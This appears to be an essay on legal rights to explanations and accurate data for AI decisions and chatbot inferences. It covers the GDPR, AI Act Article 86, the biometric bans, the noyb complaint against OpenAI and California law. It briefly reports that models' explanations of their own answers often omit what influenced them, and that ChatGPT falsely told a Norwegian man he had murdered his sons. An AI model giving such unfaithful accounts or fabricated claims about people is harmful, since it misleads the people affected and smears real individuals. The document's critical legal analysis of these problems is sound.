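Suppose an employer has a language model read job applications and reject candidates without human review. Hannah mentions in her application that she runs a support group for people with ADHD, and the model rejects her. She asks for an explanation.

The employer might forward the model's own reasons, such as "insufficient project experience". Models' explanations of their own answers often leave out what influenced those answers, so this reason may not describe the procedure actually applied. The employer would risk giving her an explanation that doesn't match the decision, as Dun & Bradstreet apparently did.

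Test runs would be a better basis for an explanation. Suppose the employer kept the full text the model received and reran it. The model rejects the application in 17 of 20 runs with the support group mentioned and in 6 of 20 without it. The employer could tell Hannah that its system usually rejects her application if it mentions the group and usually accepts it if it doesn't. This explanation is short, understandable and close to what the Court suggested. It would also give her good grounds to complain of discrimination. Attribution scores would be riskier, since they can fail to predict how the model's output changes when the data change.

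Even so, the test runs can't establish what made the difference in the one run that rejected her. The employer also chooses which changes to test. If it varied only her years of experience, it could give Hannah a true statement about the model without mentioning the support group.

Whether this is enough depends on what "procedure and principles" means for a language model. If the phrase refers to the model's internal computation, no company could currently comply, because researchers can trace only part of it. If it refers to which data affected the result and how, a company with good records could often comply. The judgment fits the second reading better, since the Court rejected step-by-step descriptions and was open to counterfactual ones. But the case concerned a credit score, and the Court did not consider language models.

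An employer could avoid much of this difficulty by using the model only to extract facts, such as years of experience, and then making the decision with a short published rule of the kind Rudin favours.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mondaq, one change would let companies rely on Article 22's exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. The digital rights network EDRi said in March 2026 that a first draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this.

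The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October 2026. The part most relevant to Hannah would let a company treat an access request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). One request to see the notes behind a diagnosis would be very unlikely to qualify.

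None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (24 November 2026), an overview by another law firm, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives this right to people affected by a decision that a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) made based on the system's output. The system must be listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure systems, which are also listed. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety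 or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions a human made with the help of AI. If a manager read the model's assessment of Hannah and then rejected her, she might have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) but could have one under Article 86. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which had campaigned for this right, wants the explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively.

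Casual statements by chatbots mostly fall outside Article 86. When Hannah's chatbot told her that she showed a strong pattern of ADHD, no organisation made a decision about her, and using a general chatbot to plan one's week isn't on the high-risk list. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on the algorithmic society, argues that the right's practical impact may be limited even for decisions. The right covers only high-risk systems and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so where the GDPR provides it, the GDPR applies instead.

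The right's starting date has become complicated. The Austrian social ministry told consumers in a manual that the right would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), often called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act. It postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties for those systems, until 2 December 2027.

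Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since then. But a deployer could argue that no system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, in which case the right has little or no effect before that.

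Some people may have to wait longer. Under the amended Act, the rules generally cover high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that screens applicants in 2028 with an unchanged system from 2026 might therefore claim that Article 86 doesn't apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

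### Claims based on faces and voices

The AI Act is stricter about some identity claims that rest on biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. It bans systems that use such data to sort people by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Other systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition are on the high-risk list, and organisations that use them must generally inform the people exposed to them.

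A company that sold a version of Wang and Kosinski's face classifier to predict people's sexual orientation would probably break the ban on inferring it from biometric data. The ban would not cover a chatbot that drew the same conclusion from someone's messages, because the words people write aren't biometric data. The person might find both conclusions equally intrusive, and the chatbot's could be just as wrong. The GDPR's rules on sensitive data apply to both.

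### The right to accurate data

An explanation concerns what caused a decision, and the GDPR deals with the accuracy of the data separately. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 lets people have errors corrected. Hannah can therefore ask the company to correct the note "takes ADHD medication" without first finding out whether it influenced the diagnosis.

A pending complaint may show how far this duty extends to what a chatbot writes. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened. But Euronews (2025) notes that ChatGPT got his hometown and the number and sex of his children right, which could have made the story more believable to anyone who knew him.

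The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. (Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR.) noyb's *Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of violating the accuracy requirement. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model to stop producing inaccurate results. A noyb lawyer quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argues that a small disclaimer about possible mistakes doesn't make up for spreading false information.

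On 24 November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, 20 months after filing it. The last entry is a June 2025 update from the Irish data protection authority, which had taken over as lead authority. So there is no decision yet on whether OpenAI broke the law.

Even if noyb wins, the error may be difficult to correct. A company can delete a note from memory, but a model may generate a false sentence each time someone asks, without the sentence being stored anywhere. The company could block answers about one man by filtering his name, but this would not make the model more accurate about anyone else.

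The facts in Holmen's case are clear, since court records can show whether someone has a murder conviction. Many identity claims are harder to call inaccurate, and nobody could prove that some, such as "is an old soul", are inaccurate. If the chatbot's memory contains "has ADHD" and a psychiatrist finds that Hannah doesn't, the note is wrong. If it contains "may have ADHD, based on messages about deadlines", the company could reply that this accurately records a guess. Hannah might then have to ask the company to add the psychiatrist's finding or delete the guess.

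### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law gives people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they provide. One of their examples is the Court of Justice's 2017 Nowak ruling. The Court accepted that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam were personal data, but made clear that the candidate couldn't use the right to correction to change his answers afterwards. As a remedy, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose giving people a way to challenge how a company reached a conclusion about them, even when they can't prove the conclusion false.

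The proposed right would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

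If this applied to Hannah's chatbot, the company would have to justify basing a psychiatric label on messages about late work and say how often the chatbot's labels are right. This would give her an argument against guesses she can't disprove.

"Acceptable" is a vague standard, and regulators could easily disagree about which data may support which conclusions about a person. But the GDPR already requires them to judge whether processing is fair, which is no more precise. A more serious problem is that testing an inference may require the data people want to protect. To find out how reliable its labels are, the company needs to compare them with psychiatrists' assessments, although it could recruit volunteers for this instead of investigating its users.

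Even a statistically reliable method could be wrong about Hannah, so she would need the right to challenge its result as well as the method.

The proposal fits chatbots less well than credit agencies. An agency decides in advance to predict whether people will pay their bills, and it can justify that one prediction. A chatbot may infer hundreds of things in a conversation, none of them planned in advance. The company could justify broad categories of inferences, such as those about health conditions, or instruct the chatbot to avoid them. But a chatbot that avoided health conditions wouldn't suggest an ADHD assessment to someone who needs one.

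### Inferences under Californian law

California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, "psychological trends" or abilities. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can request the inferences a business has generated about them, though the business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm. If Hannah lived in California and the company had stored "may have ADHD" in a profile of her, she could therefore demand to see that inference, but the law would not entitle her to know the method that produced it.

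Regulations that California approved in 2025 go further for important decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care. When an automated system replaces or largely replaces human judgment in such a decision, people can ask for information about the system's logic. Businesses already using these systems have until January 2027 to comply. As in Europe, this right applies only to decisions, so it would probably not cover a chatbot's remark to its user.
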